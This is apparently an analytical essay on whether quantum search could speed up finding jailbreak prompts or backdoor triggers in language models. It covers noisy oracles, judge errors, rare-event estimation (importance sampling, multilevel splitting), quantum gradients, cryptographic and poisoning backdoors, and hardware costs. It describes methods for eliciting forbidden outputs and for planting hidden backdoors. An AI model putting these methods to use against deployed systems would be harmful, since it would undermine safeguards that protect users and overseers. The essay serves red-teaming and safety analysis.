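The proof that no other algorithm does better adapts the hybrid argument to the squared distance between a run in which no input fails and one in which only y fails. With a perfect oracle, each query can add a similar amount to the distance itself, so the squared distance can grow as T² over T queries. Skipped queries prevent this by destroying the interference that the algorithm needs. Skipping half the queries at random, for example, has the same effect as measuring whether the query register holds y. Regev and Schiff show that each query then adds at most (1 − ε)/ε times its query magnitude on y to the squared distance. Over T queries, the magnitudes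 on all N inputs add up to T, so the squared distances for all N positions of the failing input add up to at most (1 − ε)T/ε. Each squared distance must exceed 1/10 for the algorithm to work, which gives the bound.

A low fault rate still allows a limited gain. *Quantum Search with Noisy Oracle* (2023), by Rosmanis, describes the strategy for a related kind of noise. The searcher keeps each run short enough that it will probably finish before a fault occurs, then checks the result and starts again. Suppose the oracle skips one query in 100 and each run lasts 100 rounds. About 37% of runs contain no skipped query. If we count all the others as misses, finding one failing input in a million takes about 6,800 rounds on average, and finding one in a trillion takes about 6.8 billion. Classical sampling needs about 150 times as many in both cases. With a perfect oracle, the gain would be about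 1,300-fold in the first case and 1.3 million-fold in the second.

### Making the random seed part of the input

A language model that drew fresh random bits for every answer would be a faulty oracle of this kind. Suppose one prompt in a list of N has an elicitation probability of 30% and the others never produce the forbidden output. A query would then flip the sign of that prompt's amplitude 30% of the time and otherwise do nothing. Buchholz, Kübler and Schölkopf (2023), in *Multi-Armed Bandits and Quantum Channel Oracles*, restate the theorem of Regev and Schiff for this situation. If the elicitation probability is e, finding the prompt takes on the order of N/e queries, the same as in a classical search.

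An attacker who runs the model can avoid this by putting the seed r in superposition along with the prompt x, as Brassard and colleagues do for randomised search methods. Because f(x, r) is deterministic, whether a query acts no longer depends on chance.

If the model picked new random bits during a query, those bits would also leave a trace and prevent interference. Making the seed part of the input avoids this, because uncomputing works for any deterministic calculation, as Bennett and colleagues point out.

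When the seed is part of the input, the number of rounds depends only on p, the elicitation probability averaged over prompts. The search takes about 785 rounds whether one prompt in a million fails with every seed or one in 10,000 fails with 1% of seeds.

### One lucky answer or a reliable prompt

A search over prompts and seeds may return a prompt that would almost never work again. Such a result is enough for an attacker who only wants the forbidden output, but not for one who needs a prompt that works reliably on a hosted model.

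The two goals can require very different searches. Suppose one prompt in a million fails with 95% of seeds and all the others fail with 1%. The average p is about 1%, so a search over prompt-seed pairs succeeds after about seven rounds. But only about one in 10,000 of the pairs it finds will contain the reliable prompt.

The attacker can correct this by giving each query ten seeds and flagging a prompt only if none of them produces a refusal. The reliable prompt passes this test about 60% of the time, and each of the others has a one in 10²⁰ chance of passing. The search then takes about 1,000 rounds of 20 model runs each, including the runs for uncomputing, for a total of about 20,000 runs. A classical tester can drop a prompt at its first refusal, which usually comes on the first try, and would need about 1.7 million runs. The quantum attacker therefore still needs about 80 times fewer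 runs.

The simplest way to handle a test that sometimes errs is to repeat it many times within each query, take the majority verdict, copy it, and uncompute the rest. If each run has a 10% chance of error, 21 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong majority to about one in 740,000. But the number of repetitions has to grow with the logarithm of the list's length. *Quantum Search on Bounded-Error Inputs*, by Høyer, Mosca and de Wolf, gives a method that needs fewer repetitions for long lists. It applies when the test gives the right verdict on every input at least 90% of the time, which here would mean that reliable prompts fail with at least 90% of seeds and all others with at most 10%.

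Høyer and colleagues avoid that extra factor by alternating two steps:

1. Amplify every branch of the computation with a positive verdict. This almost triples the amplitude of the reliable prompts, but also that of the false positives.
2. Test the flagged branches again and take a majority vote, which removes most of the false positives.

The number of votes increases slowly from one stage to the next. The total number of test runs remains proportional to √N, as with a perfect test.

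Buchholz and colleagues studied the more general problem of finding the option with the highest chance of success. In the jailbreak case, one prompt among N has an elicitation probability Δ higher than the others'. The following table omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Attacker's control over the seeds | Queries needed | Example: N = 10,000, Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Can put seeds in superposition | √N/Δ | 1,000 |
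| Can choose and reuse a seed, but not superpose seeds | √N/Δ² | 10,000 |
| Gets a fresh random seed with every query | N/Δ² | 1,000,000 |
| Has only classical queries | N/Δ² | 1,000,000 |

These formulas apply when the elicitation probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. With reusable seeds, Buchholz and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves the number in the table, but they only conjecture that it is the best possible. With fresh seeds, they prove that querying many prompts in superposition gives no improvement over classical search.

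### Which kinds of hardware noise matter

Controlling the seed does not protect the search from errors in the quantum computer itself. Regev and Schiff's theorem led other researchers to ask which quantum speedups can survive a faulty oracle. *Quantum Advantage with Faulty Oracle* (Lolck, Mančinska and Paraashar, 2024) proves that any quantum algorithm that makes q queries to a perfect oracle can be adapted to an oracle that skips up to half of its queries, using on the order of q³ ln q queries. The adapted algorithm replaces each original query with about q² ln q faulty ones, separated by small rotations, so that the effects of the skipped queries mostly cancel.

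Quantum algorithms therefore keep an advantage when their original speedup is sufficiently larger than cubic. One example is a method for finding counterfeit coins, which has a quartic speedup. Grover's speedup is only quadratic, so the conversion makes it worse than classical search. For q = 785, q³ is about 480 million, while blind classical sampling needs a million tries.

Depolarising noise, another kind of fault, replaces the state of one or more qubits with a random one. In *Quantum Search with Noisy Oracle*, Rosmanis considered noise that scrambles the whole query register with a fixed probability. The number of queries needed again grows in proportion to N, even if a signal tells the attacker which queries went wrong. Buchholz and colleagues found that a suitable signal would restore the square-root speedup when the fault is a skipped query. The attacker can repeat a skipped query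 because it leaves the state intact, whereas scrambling destroys the state that the search had built up.

Noise on one qubit can be enough to remove the speedup. Rosmanis (2024) proved this in *Addendum to "Quantum Search with Noisy Oracle"* for noise that can affect the same known qubit both before and after each query. An error before the query can change which input the oracle evaluates, and an error afterwards can hide that change. If the noise occurs only before each query, or only after it, adapted versions of Grover's algorithm keep the quadratic speedup.

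Shen and Choi (2026) showed that search can also tolerate noise on every qubit, provided the noise affects each qubit independently and occurs only after the query. For sufficiently long lists, their method needs fewer queries than classical search when the error rate per qubit is below about 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,000. As the error rate falls towards zero, the gain approaches the full quadratic speedup. The threshold is specific to their method, and a better method might tolerate more noise.

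At that error rate, fewer than 1% of queries on a 10,000-qubit register would be free of errors. The search can still work because a typical error affects only a small fraction of the qubits. Shen and Choi's procedure, which they call oracle distillation, queries the oracle with specially prepared superpositions in which errors on a few qubits are recognisable. Each query gives only a little information about the input of interest, so the procedure combines many of them into one nearly perfect query. The earlier impossibility theorems concern whole-query noise, which affects the entire register at once, and no code can correct arbitrary errors on all qubits together.

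Distillation is also consistent with Rosmanis's result for noise on both sides of a query, because Shen and Choi can handle such noise only if the user can interrupt the oracle partway through a query and correct errors before they spread.

An attacker with the weights does not need these special methods. The theorems about noisy oracles assume a black box whose inner workings the user cannot protect from errors, but this attacker knows every gate in the circuit that runs the model and the judge. Ordinary quantum error correction, which stores each logical qubit in many physical ones, can therefore protect the whole calculation, though this takes more qubits and time. Regev and Schiff explicitly say that their theorem does not apply when the oracle's circuit is available. Shen and Choi likewise say that distillation is unnecessary when the circuit is known.

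### When the judge flags the wrong answers

Error correction ensures that the computer calculates f correctly, but f may be wrong. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a fraction φ of all inputs. Grover's algorithm amplifies every flagged input equally, because the sign flip depends only on the judge's verdict. If φ is much larger than p, the search will nearly always return a false alarm.

The following calculation assumes, for illustration, that one input in a billion is a genuine failure (p = 10⁻⁹) and that the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 (φ = 10⁻³). It also assumes that the judge flags every genuine failure and that the attacker can recognise a false alarm by some other means after measuring it.

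1. About one input in 1,000 has a flag, so each search takes 0.785/√φ, or about 25 rounds.
2. Only one flagged input in a million is a genuine failure, so the attacker needs about φ/p, or a million, searches.
3. The total is about 25 million rounds, compared with a billion tries for classical sampling. This is a 40-fold gain.

With a perfect judge, the search would take about 25,000 rounds, a 40,000-fold gain. In general, false alarms reduce the gain from about 1.27/√p to about 1.27/√φ, so making genuine failures rarer no longer increases the quantum attacker's advantage. The table shows how quickly the gain disappears when p is one in a billion.

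| Inputs wrongly flagged | Quantum rounds in total | Gain over classical sampling | False alarms to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | 40,000-fold | 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 35,000 | 28,000-fold | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 790,000 | 1,300-fold | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 million | 40-fold | 1 million |

Each round runs the model and judge twice, the second time to uncompute, so the 40-fold gain is only about 20-fold when we count runs. A classical attacker with the same judge would also face about a million false alarms. At one minute each, checking them by hand would take either attacker about 17,000 hours.

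Missed failures do much less damage. If the judge overlooks half of the failures, this effectively halves p, so the quantum search takes about 41% more rounds and classical sampling takes twice as many tries.

The method of Høyer and colleagues can correct a judge's random errors, because repeated tests with new seeds will usually give the right verdict, but it cannot correct a mistake the judge makes every time. For example, a judge that looks for a dangerous chemical's name will flag a refusal that mentions the chemical, however often the attacker repeats the test.

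### Building a better judge into the circuit

The attacker can add a more careful judge to the quantum circuit so the search amplifies fewer false alarms. To recover most of the lost speedup, the combined judge must wrongly flag at most about a fraction p of all inputs. In the example, this means lowering the false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to about one in a billion.

Suppose the careful judge makes no mistakes but takes 100 times as long as running the model and the cheap judge together. A classical attacker uses it only on inputs the cheap judge flags, which raises the average time per try by just 10%. A standard quantum query must allow time for the careful judge on every input, so it takes 101 times as long as with the cheap judge alone. The quantum attacker's gain in running time is then about 440-fold, which is more than the 40-fold gain with the cheap judge alone but far below 40,000-fold.

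A search that treats the two judges separately can do better. *Oracles with Costs* (2015) considers a search with two tests, one that uses few resources but only narrows down the candidates, and another that uses more but gives a conclusive answer. It presents a quantum algorithm whose total resource use grows as slowly as possible. *An Improved Quantum Algorithm for 3-Tuple Lattice Sieving* (2025) applies the same arrangement to a search problem from lattice cryptanalysis, basing it on the kind of variable-time search that Ambainis and colleagues studied for computations of different lengths.

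In the jailbreak example, the root-mean-square formula gives an effective query time about 3.3 times that of the model with the fast judge, instead of 101 times. This raises the gain to about 13,000-fold, though that figure omits a logarithmic factor that would reduce it. The fast judge must still flag every genuine failure, because the careful judge examines only flagged inputs.

The accuracy of the judge an attacker can build depends on the kind of failure. A quantum circuit could run an exact check such as the parser that Reichherzer and colleagues used. For harder judgements, an attacker might require several automatic judges to agree. If three judges each wrongly flagged one input in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent, they would all wrongly flag the same input only one time in a billion. But similar judges may well err on the same answers. A chemist or a laboratory test could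 give a more reliable verdict, but neither can evaluate a superposition of answers.

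## Do attackers search blindly enough for the speedup to matter?

Even with a perfect judge and an error-corrected quantum computer, an attacker gains nothing from Grover's algorithm if an ordinary search finds the failure sooner. The savings calculated so far are relative to the 1/p tries of blind sampling, but real attackers usually know more than the judge's verdicts. They may have a score for how close an answer came to the forbidden one, or feedback from earlier attempts. If they have the model's weights, they can also calculate a gradient, which shows how much the score would rise if each part of the input changed slightly. Searches guided by this kind of information generally succeed in far fewer tries than blind ones.

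Researchers can study the difference under controlled conditions in rare-event estimation, where they first establish the true value of p by brute force and then test how well other methods estimate it with far fewer model runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution Q, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. If the original distribution D gives an input x probability D(x) and Q gives it Q(x), then x counts as D(x)/Q(x) if it is a failure and 0 if it is harmless. The average of these values over many draws from Q is an unbiased estimate of p.

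Suppose a model fails only when three particular words appear in three particular places. Under D, each word appears in its place one time in 100, independently of the others, so p is one in a million. If Q puts each word in its place half the time, the model fails on one draw in eight. Each failure has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, and an eighth of that equals p. A tester drawing from Q sees the first failure after eight tries on average, while Grover's algorithm, starting from D, takes 785 rounds.

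The difficulty is finding Q. Wu and Hilton tried two methods, both of which use gradients. One treats each position in the input separately and favours tokens that tend to raise the score of the target output. The other takes a random walk through the inputs, replacing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs with high scores, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination. The first method was more accurate on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

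Wu and Hilton gave each method 65,536 model calls, about 1/65,000 of the number of samples they had used to establish the true probabilities. A blind sample of that size has less than a 1% chance of containing an output that occurs once in ten million inputs. Both importance samplers still estimated target probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ better than blind sampling could.

These results are also relevant to attacks, because an importance sampler has to find at least one failing input before its estimate can rise above zero. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling is therefore a form of red teaming, and that almost any red-teaming method can serve as an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the weights.

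### Multilevel splitting

Another technique, multilevel splitting, replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to failing, and a ladder of levels L₁, L₂ and so on, the last of which is failure itself. The failure probability is then a product:

p = Pr(reach L₁) × Pr(reach L₂, given L₁) × … × Pr(fail, given the level before).

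If one candidate in ten gets from each level to the next, nine levels make up a one-in-a-billion failure. A search of this kind could run as follows:

1. Draw 100 inputs at random and score them.
2. Keep the ten with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the next level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 100 candidates again.
4. Make 20 random changes to each copy, undoing any change that takes it below the current level.
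5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until some candidates fail, then multiply the fractions that survived.

In the ideal case, where the random changes spread the copies evenly over the inputs above each level, this takes about 16,000 model runs, compared with a billion for blind sampling. Grover's algorithm takes about 25,000 rounds, or 50,000 runs including uncomputing, so even a perfect quantum computer would need more model runs than this classical search.

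Splitting needs a graded score to beat blind sampling. If the attacker has only the judge's verdict, every input scores 0 until one causes a failure, so there are no intermediate levels to split on.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's test problems, using the same small one-, two- and four-layer transformers. Splitting is hard to apply to text because tokens cannot change by small amounts, so Parulekar and Liu searched the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its final scores. They measured closeness by the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token.

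When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was more accurate than all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate as the best of them on the two-layer model. Its main competitor, Wu and Hilton's method, splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different samples. It can make over four billion combinations from 65,536 samples, so a classical estimator can also achieve a quadratic gain. But this method treats the two parts as independent when they may not be, and it tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

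An attacker needs a prompt that causes the failure, and neither of these activation methods provides one. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that an activation that would produce the forbidden output may not correspond to any text. A tester could still use such a method to estimate how likely a failure is without finding an example.

### Where guided search finds nothing

One finding in this research favours the quantum attacker. Parulekar and Liu report that, for the rarest targets, the methods that search the inputs themselves often find no triggering input, and their estimates fall to zero. Grover's algorithm doesn't use gradients, so uninformative gradients wouldn't slow it down. At p = 10⁻⁹ it would still need only about 25,000 rounds, or 50,000 model runs, which is fewer than the 65,536 calls that Wu and Hilton allowed each classical method.

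This is weak evidence that the targets are hard to find. A longer classical search might have found them, and a better one might have done so without more calls. The experiments also used independently drawn input tokens and single-token targets, whereas a jailbreak involves a meaningful prompt and a long answer. Nobody has tested whether the same thing happens in large models.

Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, an extreme case in which guidance is useless. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated hash, so a near miss doesn't help an attacker decide where to look next. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, although anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

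Now suppose the forbidden outputs are all hashes that begin with 30 zero bits. If the hash behaves like a random function, about one input in a billion produces such an output, so a classical attacker needs about a billion tries and Grover's algorithm about 25,700 rounds. The full square-root advantage applies here because the search has no usable structure, as the BBBV bound assumes. How much of that advantage carries over to real failures depends on how closely they resemble this example.

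### Amplifying a skilled procedure

An attacker with a quantum computer can also avoid searching blindly, because amplitude amplification can start from a skilled attack procedure. Good classical heuristics often find a solution in fewer than √N steps, and Brassard and colleagues point out that quantum search would be much less useful if it could not use them.

If one run of the procedure succeeds with probability a, amplification reduces the expected number of runs from 1/a to a number proportional to 1/√a. The saving therefore depends on a, not on the much smaller probability p that a blind draw would make the model fail.

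Suppose a procedure succeeds one time in 20. A classical attacker runs it 20 times on average. For the quantum attacker, sin²θ = 1/20 gives a starting angle θ of 12.9 degrees, and each round adds 25.8 degrees:

| Rounds | Angle | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9° | 5% |
| 1 | 38.8° | 39% |
| 2 | 64.6° | 82% |
| 3 | 90.4° | 99.99% |
| 4 | 116.3° | 80% |

The approximate formula 0.785/√a gives 3.5 rounds in place of 20 tries, and the exact calculation shows that three is best. Three rounds run the procedure four times forwards and three times backwards, for a total of seven runs instead of 20, or about a third as many.

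This assumes that the attacker knows a. If the attacker doesn't, Cade and colleagues' bound doesn't guarantee any saving when more than about one try in 132 succeeds.

The next table extends the calculation to procedures that succeed less often, again with a known value of a. It counts each forward or backward run as one run and assumes that all calls to the model occur within the procedure.

| Chance that one run succeeds | Classical runs on average | Quantum rounds | Quantum runs | Reduction |
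|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 3 | 7 | 3-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 49 | 20-fold |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 785 | 1,571 | 640-fold |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 24,800 | 49,700 | 20,000-fold |

A better search procedure helps both classical and quantum attackers, but it reduces the quantum speedup. Amplitude amplification therefore saves the least on models that a skilled classical attacker can already break.

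A skilled procedure may also make hundreds of model calls per run. With 500 calls per run and a one-in-20 chance of success, the classical attacker makes about 10,000 calls in 20 separate runs. The quantum attacker makes 3,500, but makes them all in one unbroken quantum computation. A blind quantum search for a one-in-a-billion failure takes about 50,000 model calls. A classical procedure with 500 calls per run would need fewer if it succeeded more than one time in 100.

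Amplification also doesn't shorten the procedure itself. Many guided searches improve a prompt in steps, each starting from the result of the last. Gilyén, Arunachalam and Wiebe (2017), in *Optimizing quantum optimization algorithms via faster quantum gradient computation*, analysed a simple search that follows the gradient for T steps from each of N random starting points. Quantum search reduces the factor N to √N, but T stays the same. Amplification could therefore cut the work by a factor of about 100 for an attacker who needs one lucky start among 10,000, but it wouldn't help one who needs 10,000 successive improvements from a single start.

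### Can a quantum computer find gradients faster?

Quantum computers might instead speed up the individual steps. To measure a gradient from a function's values alone, a classical program evaluates the function once at the current point and once more after changing each of its d variables. That makes d + 1 evaluations. Jordan (2005), in *Fast Quantum Algorithm for Numerical Gradient Estimation*, showed that a quantum computer needs only one, no matter how many variables there are:

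1. Prepare a superposition of many points close to the current input.
2. Evaluate the function once, turning the direction of each point's amplitude by an angle proportional to the function's value there.
3. Very close to the current input, a smooth function is almost a straight slope. The angle therefore changes at a steady rate along each axis, and that rate is one component of the gradient.
4. Apply a quantum Fourier transform, an operation that converts steady rates of turning into readable numbers, and measure all d components together.

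This is much more than a square-root saving. It does not conflict with the BBBV bound, because a nearly linear function is highly structured. *Quantum algorithms* (2023), a survey, describes Jordan's method as a generalisation of the Bernstein–Vazirani algorithm, which finds a hidden bit string g with a single query to a function that multiplies g and the input x bit by bit and adds up the results modulo 2.

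The judge's verdict can't provide a gradient, because it stays at 0 until an input fails. The attacker needs a score that varies smoothly, such as the probability of a target token, and must treat the choice of each token as continuous. For 33-token inputs and the 48,262-token vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models, the gradient has about 1.6 million components, and Jordan's method appears to replace that many evaluations with one.

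But an attacker who holds the weights would not need 1.6 million evaluations, because backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates every component of the gradient in a single backward pass through the model. Gilyén and colleagues cite the "cheap gradient principle": when a program calculates a function by ordinary arithmetic, calculating the gradient typically takes only a constant factor more work than calculating the function. They conclude that Jordan's algorithm usually gives no more than a constant-factor speedup in such cases.

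Jordan's method would help most if an attacker could make coherent queries without knowing the weights. But coherent queries normally require a copy of the weights, and anyone with a copy can use backpropagation on an ordinary computer.

Some scores are harder to calculate, and an attacker would have to estimate them by sampling. The elicitation probability of a prompt, for example, may depend on thousands of differently worded answers. A classical program needs on the order of d/ε² samples to estimate every component of a d-dimensional gradient to within ε from samples alone. The algorithm of Gilyén and colleagues needs about √d/ε queries, if the function is smooth enough and we ignore logarithmic factors. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 queries instead of 100 million samples. Gilyén and colleagues used a version of the hybrid argument to prove that no quantum algorithm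 can do substantially better for smooth functions in general, so the gain is again at most quadratic.

Backpropagation reduces even this advantage. An attacker with the weights can use it to calculate how each sampled answer's probability depends on every part of the prompt, and so estimate all the components of the gradient from the same samples.

### Failures with a secret trigger

Ordinary jailbreaks are unlike the hash example. In their 2025 transfer study, Angell, Brinkmann and He found that a jailbreak was more likely to work on a second model if the two models represented ordinary prompts similarly. This pattern would be very unlikely if failures were scattered at random. A planted backdoor can be much closer to the hash example. It is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

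*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to hide a backdoor using digital signatures. A secret key produces a signature for any message, and a public key lets anyone check it. Producing a valid signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The construction adds a signature check to an existing classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The modified model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before.

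Someone with all the weights can find the signature check and read the public key, but cannot efficiently find any input that changes the model's behaviour. Examples of such inputs do not help either, because each new message needs its own signature. The check is designed to give a searcher without the secret key no useful sign that a guess is close.

The guarantee depends on the signature scheme. If the scheme relies on large numbers being hard to factorise, a quantum attacker could recover the secret key with Shor's algorithm, without needing Grover's. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe versions based on lattice problems, which are a foundation of post-quantum cryptography. Against a well-designed scheme of that kind, there would be too many possible signatures for Grover's square-root speedup to make the search feasible.

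They also constructed a backdoor for certain simple networks that is hidden even from someone who inspects the weights. Whoever plants it tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Unlike the signature version, it uses the same secret change for every input, so anyone who sees a single example can learn how to trigger it again.

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor taught only through the labels of such examples cannot have this kind of protection. Training can install the backdoor only if it can learn the trigger rule from the examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can then learn the rule by repeating the process.

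Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. The easy trigger rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512, while the hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models learned the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. For the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

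However, half of all inputs in that experiment were triggers. When triggers are rare, a defender may have no examples to learn from, and Kaneko's theorem does not cover how to find the first one. Another of Kaneko's experiments suggests that defenders can often find one by using the model's weights. The backdoors in this experiment required up to ten secret strings to appear together, and defenders began with only the model, which they searched for likely triggers using an existing method. They could reconstruct the rule from at most 10,000 labelled inputs when it involved up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten.

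The search for a backdoor's trigger therefore stays close to unstructured only if the designer hides the trigger cryptographically, for example by storing the hash of a secret string in the model and comparing each input's hash with it. The weights then reveal the hash but not the string. The designer already knows the string, so only a tester checking the model or an attacker who wants to use someone else's backdoor would need to search for it. The following calculation assumes a single random trigger of known length and a hash with no weaknesses.

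| Length of the trigger | Classical tries on average | Grover rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 540 million | 25,700 |
| 40 bits | 550 billion | 820,000 |
| 64 bits | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 billion |
| 128 bits | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Quantum search has its clearest advantage on shorter triggers, but a designer has little reason to choose a short one. Eight random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 contain about 133 bits, which makes the trigger too long to find by either classical or quantum search.

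## When would a quantum search be faster than a classical one?

The comparisons so far have counted queries or model runs, but not how long each one takes. A quantum computer would run a language model far more slowly than an ordinary chip, so a quantum search that needs a thousand times fewer runs can still finish much later. Which search is faster depends on how rare the failure is and how much slower each quantum run is.

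### How many gates does one query take?

Running a language model consists almost entirely of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results. Producing one token uses each weight about once, so a model with a billion weights performs about a billion multiply-adds per token, or 100 billion for a 100-token answer.

On a quantum computer, each multiply-add has to be reversible. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Quantum Circuits* (2022) shows how to estimate the resources such arithmetic needs. It breaks an adding circuit down into Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1, and CNOT gates, which flip one bit if one other bit is 1. It then breaks these into simpler gates and counts the T gates, which are much harder to run on an error-corrected machine than most others. A Toffoli gate uses at least four T gates in the usual designs, while a CNOT gate uses none.

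The weights are known constants, so to multiply an input by a weight, the circuit can add one shifted copy of the input for each 1 in the weight's binary form. An 8-bit weight contains four 1s on average. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (Dallaire-Demers and BTQ Technologies Team, 2026), a study funded by the company BTQ Technologies, reports that a standard circuit for adding two n-bit numbers uses 2n − 1 Toffolis and that a design by Craig Gidney uses the equivalent of about n. With a 24-bit running total, the four additions for an average weight take about 100 Toffolis in Gidney's design and 190 in the standard one.

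At 100 Toffolis per multiply-add, one coherent query takes

10⁹ weights × 100 tokens × 100 Toffolis × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ Toffolis,

where the final 2 is for uncomputing. This leaves out the prompt, the judge and the extra work of multiplying two superposed numbers together, which the model does when it relates tokens to one another. Higher precision would also add to the total. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, point out that an operation that takes an ordinary processor one clock cycle can take thousands of Toffolis.

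Cesarone, Corradini and Scozzari (2026), in *Exact Quantum Search for Standard Quadratic Programming*, note that most work on quantum optimisation counts every query as one unit, however much computation it requires. They designed complete circuits for a class of problems that includes choosing investments, and checked 102 of them by simulation. Exact arithmetic accounted for most of the Toffoli gates. The number of queries fell quadratically, but they do not claim that the whole search would beat the best classical methods.

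### How many qubits does it take?

The intermediate results need qubits because they stay in memory until the computer uncomputes them. The weights are constants in the circuit, so they need no qubits of their own.

Suppose the model has 20 layers, each passing on about 2,000 numbers per token. Such a model calculates roughly half a million intermediate numbers per token. At one byte each, storing them for a 100-token answer would take about 400 million logical qubits. An attacker could keep only the numbers that later tokens need and uncompute the rest after each token. This would reduce the total to about 64 million qubits but double the number of Toffoli gates, because the computer would have to recalculate the discarded numbers during the final uncomputing.

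In the surface code, the error-correction method that most cost studies assume, each logical qubit is a square grid of width d with 2d² − 1 physical qubits. A wider grid makes errors rarer. Sarah D. and Peter C. (2024), in *On the practical cost of Grover for AES key recovery*, a paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, use the formula

logical error rate per cycle = 0.1 × (100e)^((d + 1)/2),

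where e is the error rate of the physical qubits and a cycle is one round of error checks. If e is one in 1,000, every increase of two in d makes logical errors ten times rarer.

A long search with hundreds of millions of logical qubits has many opportunities for error. For a search of 785 queries at the speed calculated below, the formula gives a grid width of about 49, which means 4,800 physical qubits per logical qubit. The 400 million logical qubits would then need about two trillion physical qubits.

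### How long does one query take?

The surface code cannot apply a Toffoli directly. Each Toffoli uses up a special state, which a part of the machine called a factory must first prepare to a very high accuracy. Babbush and colleagues at Google estimated that a factory of about 130,000 physical qubits would take 170 microseconds per Toffoli. They assumed a grid width of 30 and 5.5 × 30 cycles per gate, with each cycle taking one microsecond. An ordinary chip does the equivalent operation with a few transistors in well under a nanosecond.

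A query to the billion-weight model takes about 108 years with one factory, if the Toffolis run one after another at 170 microseconds each. With 17 such factories, the rate rises to 100,000 Toffolis a second and the query takes a little over six years. Babbush and colleagues expect trapped-ion computers to be about 100 times slower than superconducting ones, so the query would take about 11,000 years on a trapped-ion computer with one factory.

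More factories can shorten a query, because most multiply-adds within a layer don't depend on one another and can run in parallel. Babbush and colleagues estimate that one Toffoli gate takes about 23 qubit-seconds, meaning 23 physical qubits for one second or any equivalent combination, so a whole query takes about 460 trillion qubit-seconds. An attacker who already had two trillion qubits for storage could add two trillion more for factories and finish a query in about four minutes.

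Adding factories can't speed up a query indefinitely, because each layer depends on the one before and each token depends on the previous token. If the longest chain of dependent Toffolis is about 10,000 per token, a query has two million sequential steps, including uncomputing. At ten microseconds a step, it takes at least 20 seconds however many factories there are. Reaching that speed would require about 23 trillion qubits for factories, plus more to hold copies of numbers that several parts of the circuit use at once.

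Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to run AI models, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. The classical run takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, counting multiplications and additions separately, so at full speed the chip completes one run in about a ten-thousandth of a second. If one input in a million fails, blind sampling takes about 100 seconds on average. Grover's algorithm needs 785 queries, which take more than four hours at 20 seconds per query, about two days at four minutes and about 5,000 years at six years.

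### The break-even point

Let s be the slowdown, the cost of one coherent query divided by the cost of one classical run. The cost can be in time or money, as long as it is the same for both. Blind sampling takes 1/p runs on average, and Grover's algorithm takes 0.785/√p queries when the attacker knows p. Quantum search therefore wins when

0.785 s/√p < 1/p.

Multiplying both sides by p and dividing by 0.785 s gives √p < 1.27/s, and squaring gives

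p < 1.6/s².

The break-even failure rate falls with the square of the slowdown, so a quantum computer whose queries take 1,000 times as long as classical ones is faster only when fewer than about 1.6 inputs in a million fail. At break-even, the number of quantum queries is about 0.62 times the slowdown, or 620 in this example. Slower queries therefore lengthen the break-even search both because it needs more of them and because each one takes longer.

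The table applies this to the three designs for the billion-weight model, with a single H100 running the classical search.

| Time per coherent query | Slowdown s | Quantum search wins when p is below | Length of the search at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 2 × 10¹² | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ | 8 trillion years |
| 4 minutes | 2.4 million | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 11 years |
| 20 seconds | 200,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 29 days |

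The last row is less practical than it looks because it compares a single chip with a machine of about 25 trillion qubits. Against 1,000 chips, the slowdown is 1,000 times larger. The break-even probability falls to 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the quantum search would take 78 years to reach it. Adding quantum machines helps less than adding chips. Zalka proved that K times as many machines make a quantum search only √K times faster.

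All these figures assume a quantum attacker who knows p and a classical attacker who samples at random. If the quantum attacker does not know p, or the classical attacker has a better method, the failure must be even rarer for quantum search to be faster.

### Babbush and colleagues' estimate

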